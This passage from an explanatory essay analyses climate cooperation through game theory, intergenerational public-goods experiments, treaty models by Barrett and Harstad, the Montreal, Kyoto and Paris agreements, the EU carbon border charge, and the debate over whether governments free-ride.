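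Most people also care about their children. According to the HET Website's *Overlapping Generations*, the economist Robert Barro showed in 1974 that if parents care about their children and leave them bequests, successive generations can behave like a single planner who never dies. Such a family would not pass costs on to its descendants.

But this brings back the original dilemma. Suppose each of the ten players cares as much about their own descendants as about themselves, and the chips pay out to those descendants in 60 years. A chip still costs €0.10 and brings €0.05 to the buyer's own family and €0.45 in total to the other nine. A parent who cares only about their own family would do better to put the €0.10 in a savings account. To buy chips, players must also care about other families' descendants, though in this example a player who values a gain to another family at one ninth of a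 gain to their own would be willing to buy.

### Experiments with delayed rewards

Jennifer Jacquet, an environmental scientist, and her colleagues tested the effect of delay in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (2013) by changing when and how a threshold game paid out. They kept Milinski's set-up of six players with €40 each and a group target of €120. The payments went towards an advertisement about climate protection, and players kept whatever they didn't pay in. If the group reached the target, each player also earned €45. If it fell short, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing that €45.

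Some groups would get the €45 in cash the next day, and others after seven weeks. For the remaining groups, the researchers would spend it on planting oak trees, which would absorb carbon dioxide for decades and give later generations timber.

When the reward is cash, a selfish player should want the group to succeed, because each player ends up with €65 if everyone pays €20, compared with an average of €44.50 if nobody pays. When the reward is trees, each player ends up with €20 if everyone pays and €40 if nobody does, so the group has no selfish reason to cooperate, like the ten players whose chips pay out in 60 years.

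The Max Planck Society's summary, *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013), gives the results. The table also includes *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Hurlstone, Price and colleagues, 2020), a later Australian experiment that repeated the comparison with the same amounts in Australian dollars.

| Reward for reaching the target | Jacquet: groups that reached it | Jacquet: average paid in | Hurlstone: groups that reached it | Hurlstone: average paid in |
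|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash the next day | 7 of 10 | €108 | 9 of 10 | $117 |
| Cash after seven weeks | 4 of 10 | €83 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Trees | 0 of 11 | €57 | 2 of 10 | $77 |
| Trees, with messages about legacy | Not tested | Not tested | 7 of 10 | $105 |

Every group in the tree condition of Jacquet's experiment failed. The effect of the seven-week delay is less certain. With ten groups in each condition, the difference between seven successes without the delay and four with it could easily be due to chance. If the effect is real, it is far too large for ordinary discounting to explain, since at 3 per cent a year, a seven-week delay reduces the value of €45 by less than 20 cents.

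The trees differ from the cash not only in timing but also in benefiting other people, and a player who doubted that planting oaks did much good might have kept the money for that reason. The experiment cannot separate these motives. It does show that people are not purely selfish, since selfish players would have paid nothing and the tree groups paid €57 on average. In an essay for the IRPP, a Canadian research institute, Jacquet noted that one of these groups contributed €116 and that researchers still needed to explain why. She also complained that opponents of climate policy used the result as an excuse for inaction. The players were anonymous and could not reward or punish one another, so she expected them to cooperate less than people who had reputations to protect.

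Hurlstone and colleagues tried to persuade their players instead. Players in the fourth condition read a short text before three of the rounds. One reminded them that they would die and leave footprints on the world, another described how powerless future people are, and a third described the sacrifices of soldiers in the Second World War. All three ended with an appeal to act on climate change for the sake of later generations. Payments were 28 to 41 per cent higher in the rounds after each text than the average over the same number of rounds without a text.

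I would treat this result with caution. The players had just read an appeal from the researchers, and some may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. In these groups, equal contributions also became less common over the ten rounds and refusals to pay became more common, so the effect might not last. Still, messages that cost almost nothing closed most of the gap between trees and next-day cash.

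### Leaving something for the next group

In another kind of experiment, one group of players leaves a resource to the next. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, gave groups of five, called generations, a pool of 100 units. Each player could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next generation if the group took no more than 50 in total; otherwise, every later generation got nothing. After each generation, there was an 80 per cent chance that another would follow.

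Sixty-eight per cent of players took no more than their fair share of 10 units, whereas a selfish group would take all 100 units. But only four of the 18 pools that should have passed to a second generation survived, and none lasted to a fourth generation. A minority who took far more than their share caused most of the failures.

The players then voted on how much to take. Each proposed an amount for everyone, and every player got the median (middle) of the five proposals. All 20 pools survived in every generation. Voting cannot help a group whose members are all selfish, because they would all vote to take 20 units each, but it stops a selfish minority from depleting the pool.

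The voting rule itself accounts for part of the improvement. If 68 per cent of players take their fair share, the chance that at least three in a random group of five do so is about 81 per cent. When people could vote, the proportion proposing 10 units or fewer also rose to 88 per cent, which raises the chance of such a majority to almost 99 per cent. Hauser and colleagues think the vote reassured conditional cooperators, who limit what they take if they expect others to do the same, that nobody could take advantage of them.

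Voting preserved the shared pool far more often when it bound all five players. In another version of the game, the vote bound only three, and the other two took what they liked. When Hauser and colleagues simulated 15 generations from the players' choices, 84 per cent of pools survived under full voting and 1.5 per cent under partial voting. They compare partial voting to the Kyoto Protocol, which bound only some countries.

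Voting also works when people don't know how much is safe to take. Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, set the limit at 40 units but told some groups only that it lay between 30 and 50. Whether or not players knew the limit, about a fifth of pools refilled without a vote and about 85 per cent with one. This is more encouraging than Barrett and Dannenberg's results with an unknown threshold, where non-binding pledges failed every time. But the players voted directly on how much to take, and governments rarely decide that way. Balmford and colleagues cite an experiment in which electing representatives to decide for the group led to less cooperation.

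Countries have no common government that could impose a vote on them all, so Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, tested whether people would police one another instead. Each player in a group of three got €10, and the group had to put a total of €15 into an account for the next group to receive anything. In half the sessions, players could pay to reduce the earnings of others in their own group. A selfish player has even less reason to punish here than in Ostrom's experiments, because the punisher loses nothing when another player gives too little.

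Money reached 33 per cent of the possible later generations when players could use punishment, and 14 per cent when they couldn't. The last of the four generations received money in three of the 18 sessions with punishment and in none of the 17 without. People will pay to protect strangers who come after them, but in this experiment they didn't pay nearly enough to protect most later generations.

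A personal stake in the future helped even less. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (2021), Chang, Kristensen and colleagues told half of 430 students in Singapore that they had a 50 per cent chance of inheriting the pool themselves. Of these students, 46 per cent took no more than their fair share, compared with 36 per cent of the rest. All but one of the groups still took too much.

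The stake was probably too small to change a selfish player's choice. Each student gave up 10 points by taking a fair share. A full pool would have given each of them at most about six more points in the next part than a depleted one, and they had only a 50% chance of getting it. The stake even backfired when the researchers played the sound of a busy café. Chang and colleagues suggest that the noise made the group seem larger, which made players less confident that the pool would survive for them to inherit. People who expect others to ruin a resource have a reason to take what they can and leave their children the money instead.

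*Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future* (Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of Gardiner's claim, comparing generations of three players with generations of one. Each generation drew from a pool of 60 units, which refilled if the generation took no more than 30. Single players were in conflict only with later generations, and 97.8 per cent of those in the first generation left enough for the pool to refill. In groups of three, 69.9 per cent of players took no more than their fair share. Bayle and colleagues estimate that, at these rates of cooperation, a pool would last 4.7 of the five generations with single players and 1.7 with groups of three.

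They conclude that the main obstacle is conflict among people alive at the same time, not indifference to later generations. This seriously challenges Gardiner's argument, which predicts that single players would take everything. But the players chose before they knew which generation they would be in, which may have encouraged them to consider the other generations' position. They were also saving the pool for living participants in the same study, who would receive money much as they did. When the benefit went to people decades in the future, in the form of trees, only two of 21 groups paid enough without persuasion.

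Even if Bayle and colleagues are right about real generations, the problem among the living is closer to a stag hunt than a prisoner's dilemma for anyone who wants to protect later people but doubts that others will help. That person needs assurance that others will hold back too, and a binding vote can provide it.

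## Treaties, trade penalties and conditional promises

Countries have treaties rather than binding votes, and each country may refuse to sign a treaty and can usually leave one it has joined. If nobody can punish the countries that stay out, a treaty lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

### Why the treaty stays small

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found that self-enforcing treaties can do little when many countries share a problem. A simpler model in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) shows why. It adds a treaty to the ten-player chip game. Players first decide whether to sign. The members then choose whatever earns them the most as a group, and they keep their word. Outsiders choose separately and buy nothing.

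A chip costs €0.10 and pays €0.05 to every player, so if k members buy one chip each, every member nets €0.05k − €0.10. Two members break even. Three members net €0.05 each, while each of the seven outsiders nets €0.15 without spending anything.

If one of the three members leaves, the other two no longer gain by buying, so they stop, and the one who left gets nothing instead of €0.05. (In the earlier example, a player who dropped out of a group of three did better only because the other two carried on.) If a fourth player signs, each of the four nets €0.10, but that player was getting €0.15 outside the treaty. The treaty therefore stops at three members, each of whom would rather be one of the seven outsiders. Barrett compares the decision to sign with the game of chicken, since each player hopes that others will sign but would sign if too few did.

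The number of treaty members is the smallest whole number above c/b, where c is the cost of a chip and b is what it pays each player. It does not depend on the number of players, so two hundred players with these payoffs would also form a treaty of three. More expensive chips produce larger treaties. The table assumes that each member buys one chip.

| Cost of a chip | Members | Each member nets | Each outsider nets | Each would net if all ten signed |
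|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0.10 | 3 | €0.05 | €0.15 | €0.40 |
| €0.25 | 6 | €0.05 | €0.30 | €0.25 |
| €0.45 | 10 | €0.05 | No outsiders | €0.05 |

When chips cost €0.10, the treaty brings the ten players €1.20 out of a possible €4. When chips cost €0.45, everyone signs and the players gain the full amount possible, which is only €0.50. Barrett concludes that the world can sustain full cooperation by treaty only when there is little to gain from it. He found the same limit on membership when the game is repeated, because a larger group would rather forgive a defector than carry out the punishment.

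The result is similar when each further cut costs more than the last. In a worked example of Barrett's 1994 theory from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, ten identical countries earn 3,800 each without a treaty and would earn 20,000 each if all cooperated. Three countries can form a stable treaty, which gives them 4,600 each and the outsiders 6,200. A fourth country would earn only 5,600 by joining, so it stays out. The treaty achieves about 12 per cent of the gain from full cooperation.

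### Models with larger treaties

Many real treaties have far more than three members. Economists call this the paradox of international agreements, and Harstad (2024), in *On International Cooperation*, reviews attempts to resolve it. The prediction of a small treaty follows from strong assumptions: the countries are identical, there is only one treaty, members cannot restrict trade or pay others to join, and the rest stay when one country leaves.

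Changing the last assumption makes a big difference to which treaties are stable. Take a treaty of five in the FAO's example, where each member earns 7,000. A country that left would earn 8,600 if the other four continued. But a treaty of four is not stable, so another country would leave too, and the first to leave would end up with 6,200. A government that anticipates this stays in. By the same reasoning, treaties of 8, 13 and 20 are also stable, at least if countries that leave can never come back.

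Harstad's own explanation, which he developed with Marco Battaglini, depends on how long the treaty lasts. If a treaty limits emissions but leaves each country to decide how much to invest in clean energy, a country that expects new negotiations soon has a reason to put off building wind farms. Once it has them, cutting emissions costs it less, and the others will press it to accept a tighter limit. Short treaties therefore discourage investment. If an expected member stays out, the rest may sign only a short treaty and wait for it to return. The absent country then suffers from the low investment too, which makes staying out less attractive.

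With a discount factor of 0.9, Harstad's formulas allow a treaty of up to 21 countries if the cost of clean investment rises as steeply as the cost of using less energy. If it rises twice as steeply, they allow only four. Other economists found that the treaty shrinks again if investment is timed so that short treaties no longer discourage it. So the limit of three does not hold in every model, but the models that allow larger treaties depend on details that nobody has measured for real governments.

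They also assume that members keep their promises. Barrett argues that a treaty that can stop countries from leaving can also stop them from cheating, since the worst a cheat can do is behave like an outsider. Harstad thinks cheating may be harder to prevent than leaving, because the other members cut their emissions as promised until they notice it.

### A penalty for staying out

A treaty can do better if its members can penalize outsiders. Suppose that signing commits a player to buying all ten chips, that trade between any two of the ten players earns each of the two €0.20 a round, and that members refuse to trade with outsiders.

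| Others who sign | Result of signing | Result of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −€0.50 | €1.80 |
| 3 | €1.60 | €2.70 |
| 5 | €3.00 | €3.30 |
| 6 | €3.70 | €3.60 |
| 9 | €5.80 | €4.50 |

Without the trade ban, staying out was better by €0.50 in every row. With the ban, a player does better by signing once six others have. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game in which everyone signing and nobody signing are both equilibria.

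A minimum participation clause can get the players to the better outcome. If the treaty takes effect only after seven of the ten have signed, the early signatories risk nothing, and the other three then gain by joining. Barrett (1997), in *The strategy of trade sanctions in international environmental agreements*, found that a credible threat of sanctions combined with such a clause can sustain full cooperation without the members ever having to restrict trade.

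The threat has to be credible, but if nine members shut out the tenth player, each of the nine also loses €0.20 a round. They might do it anyway to prevent leakage, a rise in emissions elsewhere caused by a cut in one place. If outsiders could sell freely to members, polluting factories might move outside the group. But Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, found that an embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or even counterproductive in a model with two unlike groups of countries.

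### The Montreal Protocol

The best-known treaty with a trade penalty is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It restricted trade with countries that had not joined, covering these substances and many products containing them. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated the protocol and every member of the United Nations later ratified it. Developed countries stopped using CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010.

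*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* gives other reasons for this success. Reasonable substitutes for CFCs were available, the link with skin cancer was easy to explain, and for most countries the benefits exceeded the costs. Barrett partly agrees. By his calculations, every industrial country would have wanted to ban the chemicals even if no other country did, so these countries did not face a prisoner's dilemma. The difficulty was to make a ban attractive to poorer countries, which needed help with the cost, and to stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Cheap substitutes can therefore explain why rich countries acted, but the trade penalty was still important for keeping production from moving.

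The Kigali Amendment of 2016 comes closer to a test. It limits hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), the replacements for CFCs that spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases, under the Montreal Protocol's rules. *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* compares emissions in participating countries with a weighted average of emissions in non-participating ones. It finds a sharp fall in HFCs under Kigali but no detectable effect from the two main climate treaties, Kyoto and Paris. This supports the trade-penalty explanation, since the treaties involved much the same countries. It does not rule out the rival explanation, because HFCs come from a few industries and are easier to replace than coal, oil and gas.

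### Kyoto and Paris

| | Montreal (1987) | Kyoto (1997) | Paris (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How countries set limits | Joint negotiation | Joint negotiation | Each writes its own pledge |
| Legally binding limits | Yes | Yes | No |
| Countries taking part | Every UN member | 37 with limits | 195 |
| Trade penalty for outsiders | Yes | No | No |

The Kyoto Protocol set binding limits only for richer countries. Canada found its limit too costly and withdrew in 2011 without a serious penalty. Under the Paris Agreement, governments revise their pledges every five years, and other countries review them but cannot enforce them.

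Harstad's model shows how weaker promises might do some good. Let w be the weight each country gives to the other members' interests when it sets its own limit. Full joint negotiation corresponds to w = 1, and countries that write their own pledges probably give the others less weight. A treaty is stable with up to 1 + 2/w members, which is 3 when w is 1, 21 when w is 0.1 and 201 when w is 0.01. Each member makes the same cut in all three cases, because the larger number of members offsets the lower weight given to each, so the total cut grows with the number of members.

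This argument gives the Paris design real but limited support. With 201 identical countries, the cut that would be best for all of them is a hundred times larger than the one this treaty achieves. Harstad also finds that the broad, shallow treaty is better only if there are many important countries to attract and few that would take part in a stricter one anyway. He thinks this describes the 2010s better than the 1990s, because several developing countries had become large economies and some of Kyoto's original members no longer wanted binding limits.

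In Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*, Barrett argues that governments want "some kind of assurance that others will contribute" and that the Paris agreement does not provide it. In his experiment with Dannenberg, pledges also gave players no such assurance when nobody knew the threshold.

### Climate clubs and the European border charge

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed adapting the Montreal Protocol's trade penalties to climate change. Members of his climate club would all charge a minimum price for carbon emissions and put a tariff on imports from countries that did not. A tariff is easier to maintain than a ban because it raises money and foreign sellers may bear part of the cost. Barrett and Dannenberg (2018), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, report that the club in Nordhaus's calculations could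 produce full, partial or no cooperation, depending on the tariff and the social cost of carbon. They later found, in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements* (2022), that when countries decide separately whether to tie trade to climate policy, the best case is a coordination game in which players may not reach the better equilibrium.

In *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements*, Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri (2026) propose that the existing agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO) lapse unless all members accept a common carbon price. Average consumption would be 2.6 per cent lower without the WTO, so most countries have much to lose. The highest price that every country would accept is $61 a tonne, which would reduce the world's emissions by 38 per cent. At any higher price, Venezuela would be the first to leave, followed by Nigeria and Russia. If a fund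 used carbon taxes collected at borders to compensate the countries that lost most, the price could rise to $99 or more, depending on how the fund shared out the money.

These figures measure what countries would accept if they believed the threat. Ending the WTO would hurt the countries that made the threat along with everyone else, as the GRIM strategy does in a repeated game. A government that doubted they would carry it out could refuse the carbon price and expect to keep its trade.

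The European Union's border charge is much more modest. European factories must hold permits for their emissions, and the EU has long given many permits away so that these factories can compete with foreign ones that pay nothing. The EU created the charge, the carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM), to replace those free permits, which it is gradually withdrawing (Neder, 2026, *A guide to the EU CBAM*). The charge has been fully in force since January 2026 and covers imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. In December, negotiators provisionally agreed to strengthen it (Reuters, 2026, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*). The agreement would add 417 products from 2028, with an emergency brake if prices spike (Silva, 2026, *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension*).

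The charge makes foreign producers pay what European ones pay, and only on the goods they sell in Europe, whereas Nordhaus's tariff punishes countries for having a weak climate policy. It still gives other governments a reason to price carbon, because importers can deduct what producers have already paid at home. Suppose the charge is €80 a tonne. If Turkey has no carbon price, the importer of Turkish steel pays the whole €80 in Europe. If Turkey charges €30, the importer pays €50 and the Turkish treasury keeps the €30. The steel costs the same in both cases, so Turkey gains the revenue without losing sales to Europe.

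There is some sign that the EU's carbon border charge is leading other countries to price carbon. The deduction rules that the European Commission set in November 2026 name Turkey's carbon market, as Haas (2026) reports in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*. Turkey may have had other reasons for creating that market, though, and the timing alone does not show how much the border charge contributed. Norway and Iceland will apply the charge from 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU’s carbon border policy, expanding impact zone* (2026), but they already belonged to the EU's carbon market, so they are not examples of outsiders responding to the charge. The incentive is also narrow, because a country that exports a twentieth of its steel to Europe gains little revenue from the deduction and could collect it by taxing only those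 exports.

### Promises that depend on other promises

An assurance contract is a promise that binds only if enough others make it too. These contracts need no penalty for outsiders, and economists have studied them since the 1980s. Suppose the ten players can sign a contract to buy all their chips, and it takes effect only if all ten sign. Signing is never worse than refusing. A player who signs loses nothing if somebody else refuses, and if the other nine have signed, the tenth gets €4 by signing and nothing by refusing.

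This solution has two weaknesses. One careless or hostile player can block the contract, which is far more likely with 190 countries than with ten players. The threat to do nothing is also hard to believe. If nine players have signed and the tenth refuses, the nine could drop the condition and net €3.50 each. The tenth expects this and holds out for €4.50. In this game, signatories would want to waive any minimum above three, so the result is again Barrett's small treaty. He notes that most treaties end up with more members than their minimum requires, which suggests that the clause usually helps countries coordinate and does little to deter free riders.

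The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed paying those who sign a contract if it fails because too few people sign it. If a sponsor promises each signatory €0.10 in that case, signing is strictly better than not signing, whatever the others do, and the sponsor pays nothing if everyone signs. Among countries, it is unclear who the sponsor would be or why a government would trust it to pay.

Countries could also promise to match one another's efforts. In the two-country game, a cut costs 3 and brings each country 2, so neither country cuts. If B promises to cut if and only if A does, A's cut still costs 3 but brings A 4, 2 from each country's cut, so A cuts, B follows, and both gain 1. B could still do better by breaking its promise after A has cut. *Combating climate change with matching-commitment agreements* notes that in its own model, too, the original game returns if countries are free to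 go back on their matching promises. The model relies on the custom in international law that treaties bind those who sign them, which gives a promise some force but does not oblige any country to make one.

### Early action that lowers the cost for others

Hale (2018), in *Catalytic cooperation*, observes that many countries, cities and companies have taken costly action on climate change without any guarantee that others would follow. He gives three reasons why this can make sense. Cutting emissions often brings private benefits, such as cleaner air or new industries. Countries differ greatly in what they gain and pay. Action by some can also make later action cheaper for the rest. He argues that free riding is a smaller obstacle than many actors' lack of a reason to start.

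In the chip game, ten chips cost €1 and return €0.50 to the buyer, so a player needs a private benefit of more than €0.50 to buy them alone. Suppose that each purchase makes the next player's ten chips €0.05 cheaper, and that the ten players' private benefits are €0.52, €0.47, €0.42 and so on down to €0.07. The first player buys, which lowers the second player's threshold to €0.45, so the second buys too, and so on until all ten have bought without any agreement or threat. But if the second player's private benefit were €0.40, nobody would follow the first.

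Hale sees the Paris Agreement as an institution for starting and sustaining such a chain. Repeated pledges give governments regular chances to do more as costs fall, and cities and companies can move ahead of reluctant governments. The finding that Paris had no effect on emissions is weaker evidence against this view than it seems, because comparing countries inside and outside the treaty misses reductions that happen in both. If German subsidies make solar panels cheaper everywhere, for example, emissions fall in both groups.

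In Harstad's models, when one country invests early in clean energy, the others expect it to emit less and so do less themselves, which works against Hale's effect. The early investor may also have to accept a tighter limit in the next negotiation. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the kind of action. Solar panels and batteries became much cheaper as countries bought more of them, but leaving a forest standing in one country does not make it cheaper to do so in another.

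Ostrom expected small groups to act for local benefits and thought their efforts could add up. Milinski and Marotzke (2022) tested this in *Economic experiments support Ostrom’s polycentric approach to mitigating climate change*. In their experiment, 396 students played the 90 per cent version of Milinski's threshold game in groups of nine with a target of €180. Some groups played as a single unit. Others were split into three teams of three, each with its own target of €60. Players whose team reached its target received a bonus of up to €8 each, which represented savings on energy bills.

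Groups with local targets and bonuses collected significantly more than €180 on average, while undivided groups did not. Players with a bonus were less likely to give nothing and more likely to give a fair share. These results support Ostrom, but the local targets and bonuses were introduced together, so their effects can't be separated. The bonus was also money from outside the game, and it covered up to two-fifths of a fair contribution. Real local benefits of that size would remove much of the dilemma by themselves.

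In other groups, teams could pay to fine another team. They did so almost once a round, mostly against the teams that gave least, but total contributions were no higher than in similar groups without fines. Each fine hit every member of a team, and members who had paid their share then gave less. The fines were only €2 a player, so the result is weak evidence about a trade ban as costly as the Montreal Protocol's. Still, it suggests a reason to prefer Europe's charge on the carbon in each product to a tariff on everything a country exports, because the tariff would also hit producers that had already cleaned up.

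## Whether governments behave as free riders

Treaties with trade penalties are a remedy for free riding, in which governments hold back in the hope that others will pay. Aklin and Mildenberger reviewed governments' action on climate change since about 1990 and concluded that free riding isn't needed to explain it. The dispute that followed is unresolved, partly because the two sides disagree about what a free rider would do.

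### Climate policy without the United States

Aklin and Mildenberger distinguish a strong form of the free-riding theory from weaker ones. In the strong form, a government will not make serious emissions cuts until a treaty stops other countries from free riding, and it strengthens or weakens its policy as they do. In the weaker forms, a government may act alone, but it does less than it would if it were not worried about free riders. If distributive conflict is the main obstacle, policy should instead change when power shifts at home, for instance after an election.

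The northern European carbon taxes are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the free-rider explanation. Finland introduced the first one in 1990, and Norway, Sweden and Denmark had followed by 1992, when no treaty limited any country's carbon dioxide emissions. Governments did not agree the Kyoto Protocol until 1997.

A harder test came in March 2001, when the United States, then the world's largest emitter, rejected the Kyoto Protocol under President George W. Bush. If governments matched one another's efforts, the remaining members would have dropped out or slowed down. Instead, the European Union ratified the protocol in 2002, passed the law creating its carbon market in 2003 and opened the market in 2005. Aklin and Mildenberger found no slowdown in the adoption of climate policies after 2001.

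American politics seems to offer better evidence of free riding. In 1997 the Senate voted 95–0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any climate treaty that did not also commit developing countries to limit emissions. Houser, Larsen and Greenstone (2023), in *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges to Reduce Greenhouse Gas Emissions?*, cite the vote as a sign that doubts about reciprocity have held the United States back. Aklin and Mildenberger attribute the vote to domestic conflict.

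The vote is consistent with both readings. Governments had already agreed in 1995 that the coming treaty would put no new limits on developing countries, so a senator who wanted no treaty at all could safely demand such limits. A senator who sincerely wanted China to do its share would have voted the same way. The resolution also opposed any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy, regardless of other countries' efforts. One of its two sponsors, Robert Byrd, represented the coal state of West Virginia.

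During the 2000 campaign, George W. Bush promised mandatory limits on carbon dioxide from power stations. He dropped the promise within two months of taking office, after lobbying by the coal industry and Republican senators. His letter announcing the reversal complained that Kyoto exempted China and India, but that had been equally true when he made the promise. Other countries' policies had barely changed in the meantime, so they don't explain the reversal well.

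Canada and Australia also fit distributive conflict fairly well. Canada ratified Kyoto in 2002, after the United States, its largest trading partner, had left, and withdrew in 2011 under a Conservative government with its base in oil-producing Alberta. Australia's conservative government refused to ratify Kyoto. Labor ratified it within days of taking office in 2007 and introduced a carbon price in 2012, which the next conservative government abolished in 2014. The United States stayed outside Kyoto the whole time, so its absence cannot explain why Australian policy kept changing.

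But Canada did pay attention to the United States. At Kyoto its negotiators had instructions to set their target in relation to Washington's, and the minister who announced Canada's withdrawal in 2011 complained that the treaty did not cover the two largest emitters, the United States and China. Ministers may say such things because they sound better than citing the oil industry's interests, but they may also mean them.

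### What a free rider would have done

Most of this evidence counts against the idea that governments reciprocate. Kennard and Schnakenberg object that free riders do not reciprocate either, and may still contribute something. Free riders ignore what the others buy in the basic ten-player game, but in the version with diminishing benefits they make up for what others stop buying. If a player who was buying eight of the group's 20 chips leaves, the others gain by buying eight more between them.

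Free riders would therefore have cut emissions as much after the American exit as before, or a little more. Europeans in 2001 had, if anything, a stronger reason to cut, since more American pollution meant each European tonne would add to a warmer and more dangerous climate. On this view, the European carbon market is not evidence against free riding.

Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) replied in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* that they still see no evidence that free riding shapes climate policy.

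Kennard and Schnakenberg are right about the models. If players would never have reciprocated, we learn nothing about them from a test that finds no reciprocity. Aklin and Mildenberger had conceded in 2020 that the weaker forms of the theory, and even the strong one, often lead to the same observations as distributive conflict. But observations that fit both theories don't support distributive conflict either.

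Aklin and Mildenberger are right about how people use the theory, though. "We will act when China acts" is a familiar argument in parliaments, and it describes a government that would reciprocate, not one whose dominant strategy is to do nothing. Their evidence is a fair answer to politicians who say unilateral policy is hopeless because everyone else will stop. They are also right that a theory compatible with any level of action needs positive evidence.

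How strict a policy is may be more informative than whether it exists. Finland's first carbon tax was only about €1 a tonne, which a small country might well charge out of self-interest alone. Sweden's tax began in 1991 at 250 kronor a tonne, about $40 at the time, and has since risen above $100. Even on Bilal and Känzig's very high estimates of climate damage, a country that bears 1 per cent of the world's damage loses only about $14 for each tonne it emits, and Sweden has less than 1 per cent of the world economy. A free-riding Swedish government would not have set the tax nearly so high for the sake of the climate.

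Sweden's carbon tax had other purposes, however, as part of a reform that cut income taxes, so much of what Swedes paid for fuel came back to them. In 1993 the government also lowered the rate for industry to a quarter of what households paid. Distributive conflict easily explains that concession, since factory owners and unions are better organised than people with oil heating. But so does the fear that factories would move to countries without a carbon tax, which depends on other countries' policies. Canada's rebates to its oil industry also fit both explanations.

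### Owners of threatened assets

The case for distributive conflict is stronger if it can explain who resists climate policy and when. Colgan, Green and Hale (2020), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, divide the economy into assets that cause climate change, such as oil fields, cattle farms and coal plants, and assets that suffer from it, such as coastal houses and fisheries. Climate policy lowers the value of the polluting assets and climate change lowers the value of the vulnerable ones, so each group of owners tries to pass the loss to the other.

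The owners of polluting assets organised earlier because they had more to lose and there were fewer of them. Colgan, Green and Hale draw here on the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who applied Olson's argument about large groups to regulation. An oil company that helps defeat a carbon tax keeps a large share of the gain, whereas a voter who campaigns for the tax gets a tiny share of the benefit. The five largest private oil companies spend more than $200 million a year on climate lobbying. This explanation also involves free riding, but among citizens, each of whom leaves the campaigning to others.

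Some people have little chance of escaping the loss. In the Polish town of Bełchatów, one company employs 8,000 people in a coal mine and power stations that supply a fifth of Poland's electricity, and the rest of the 60,000 residents depend on it indirectly. An investment fund can sell its coal shares in an afternoon, but miners cannot end their dependence on the town so easily, and those who retrain may have to accept lower pay.

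Saudi Arabia is the clearest case of a government whose behaviour looks like free riding but probably isn't. Saudi officials worked hard to undermine a United Nations scientific report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. A free rider wants other countries to cut their emissions, but an oil exporter loses customers when they do. In the two-country game, each country gets 1 if both cut and 0 if neither does. Suppose country B exports oil and loses a further 5 in sales when A cuts. If both cut, B ends up with −4. B therefore prefers that neither cut, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty requiring both to cut would leave B worse off unless other countries compensated it.

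Few governments depend on oil as much as Saudi Arabia's. In most countries, free riding and domestic conflict probably combine to explain inaction, because what a government sees as its national interest depends on whom it listens to. Melnick credits Kennard and Schnakenberg with the point that conflict inside countries is compatible with free riding between them.

Suppose a measure costs a country $20 for each tonne of emissions it avoids and prevents $30 of damage to that country. Mine owners and miners bear $15 of the cost and everyone else bears $5. If the government gives the mining interests' losses three times the normal weight, it counts the cost as $50 and rejects the measure. The country would have gained by acting alone, so this is not free riding.

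| Change | Cost the government counts | Benefit it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $30 | Rejects the measure |
| Mining interests' weight falls from 3 to 1.5 | $27.50 | $30 | Adopts it |
| Treaty makes other countries match the cut | $50 | $200 | Adopts it |

Here $200 is the damage a tonne does to the whole world, and the country gains the equivalent if everyone else cuts in proportion. Either change is enough, so a treaty can help even where the immediate obstacle is a coal lobby. Aklin and Mildenberger's argument tends to obscure this. For a measure that costs $100 a tonne, weakening the lobby would not be enough, because even with equal weights the government would count a cost of $100 against a benefit of $30. It would still need the treaty.

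In the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs stay fixed, but Colgan, Green and Hale expect them to change as policy proceeds. A law that closes coal plants leaves fewer coal owners to fight the next law. Car makers that have invested in electric vehicles start to support rules they used to resist. Owners of vulnerable assets also organise as their losses become visible. In 2017, investors holding $22 trillion wrote to the G20 governments in support of the Paris Agreement, and the following year Californian crab fishermen sued 30 fossil fuel companies. The process can reverse if polluting industries block policy long enough to keep their wealth.

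This account is plausible, but the lobbying figures alone don't show that lobbying decides policy. Companies also lobby for measures that would have passed anyway, and against measures that pass despite their opposition. Norway also fits the theory poorly, since it has prospered from oil but still adopted one of the first carbon taxes. Colgan, Green and Hale point to its culture and to its sovereign wealth fund, which turned oil income into investments that do not depend on oil. They consider the balance of assets a good first approximation, and think institutions and beliefs explain many of the exceptions.

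### Whether countries follow one another

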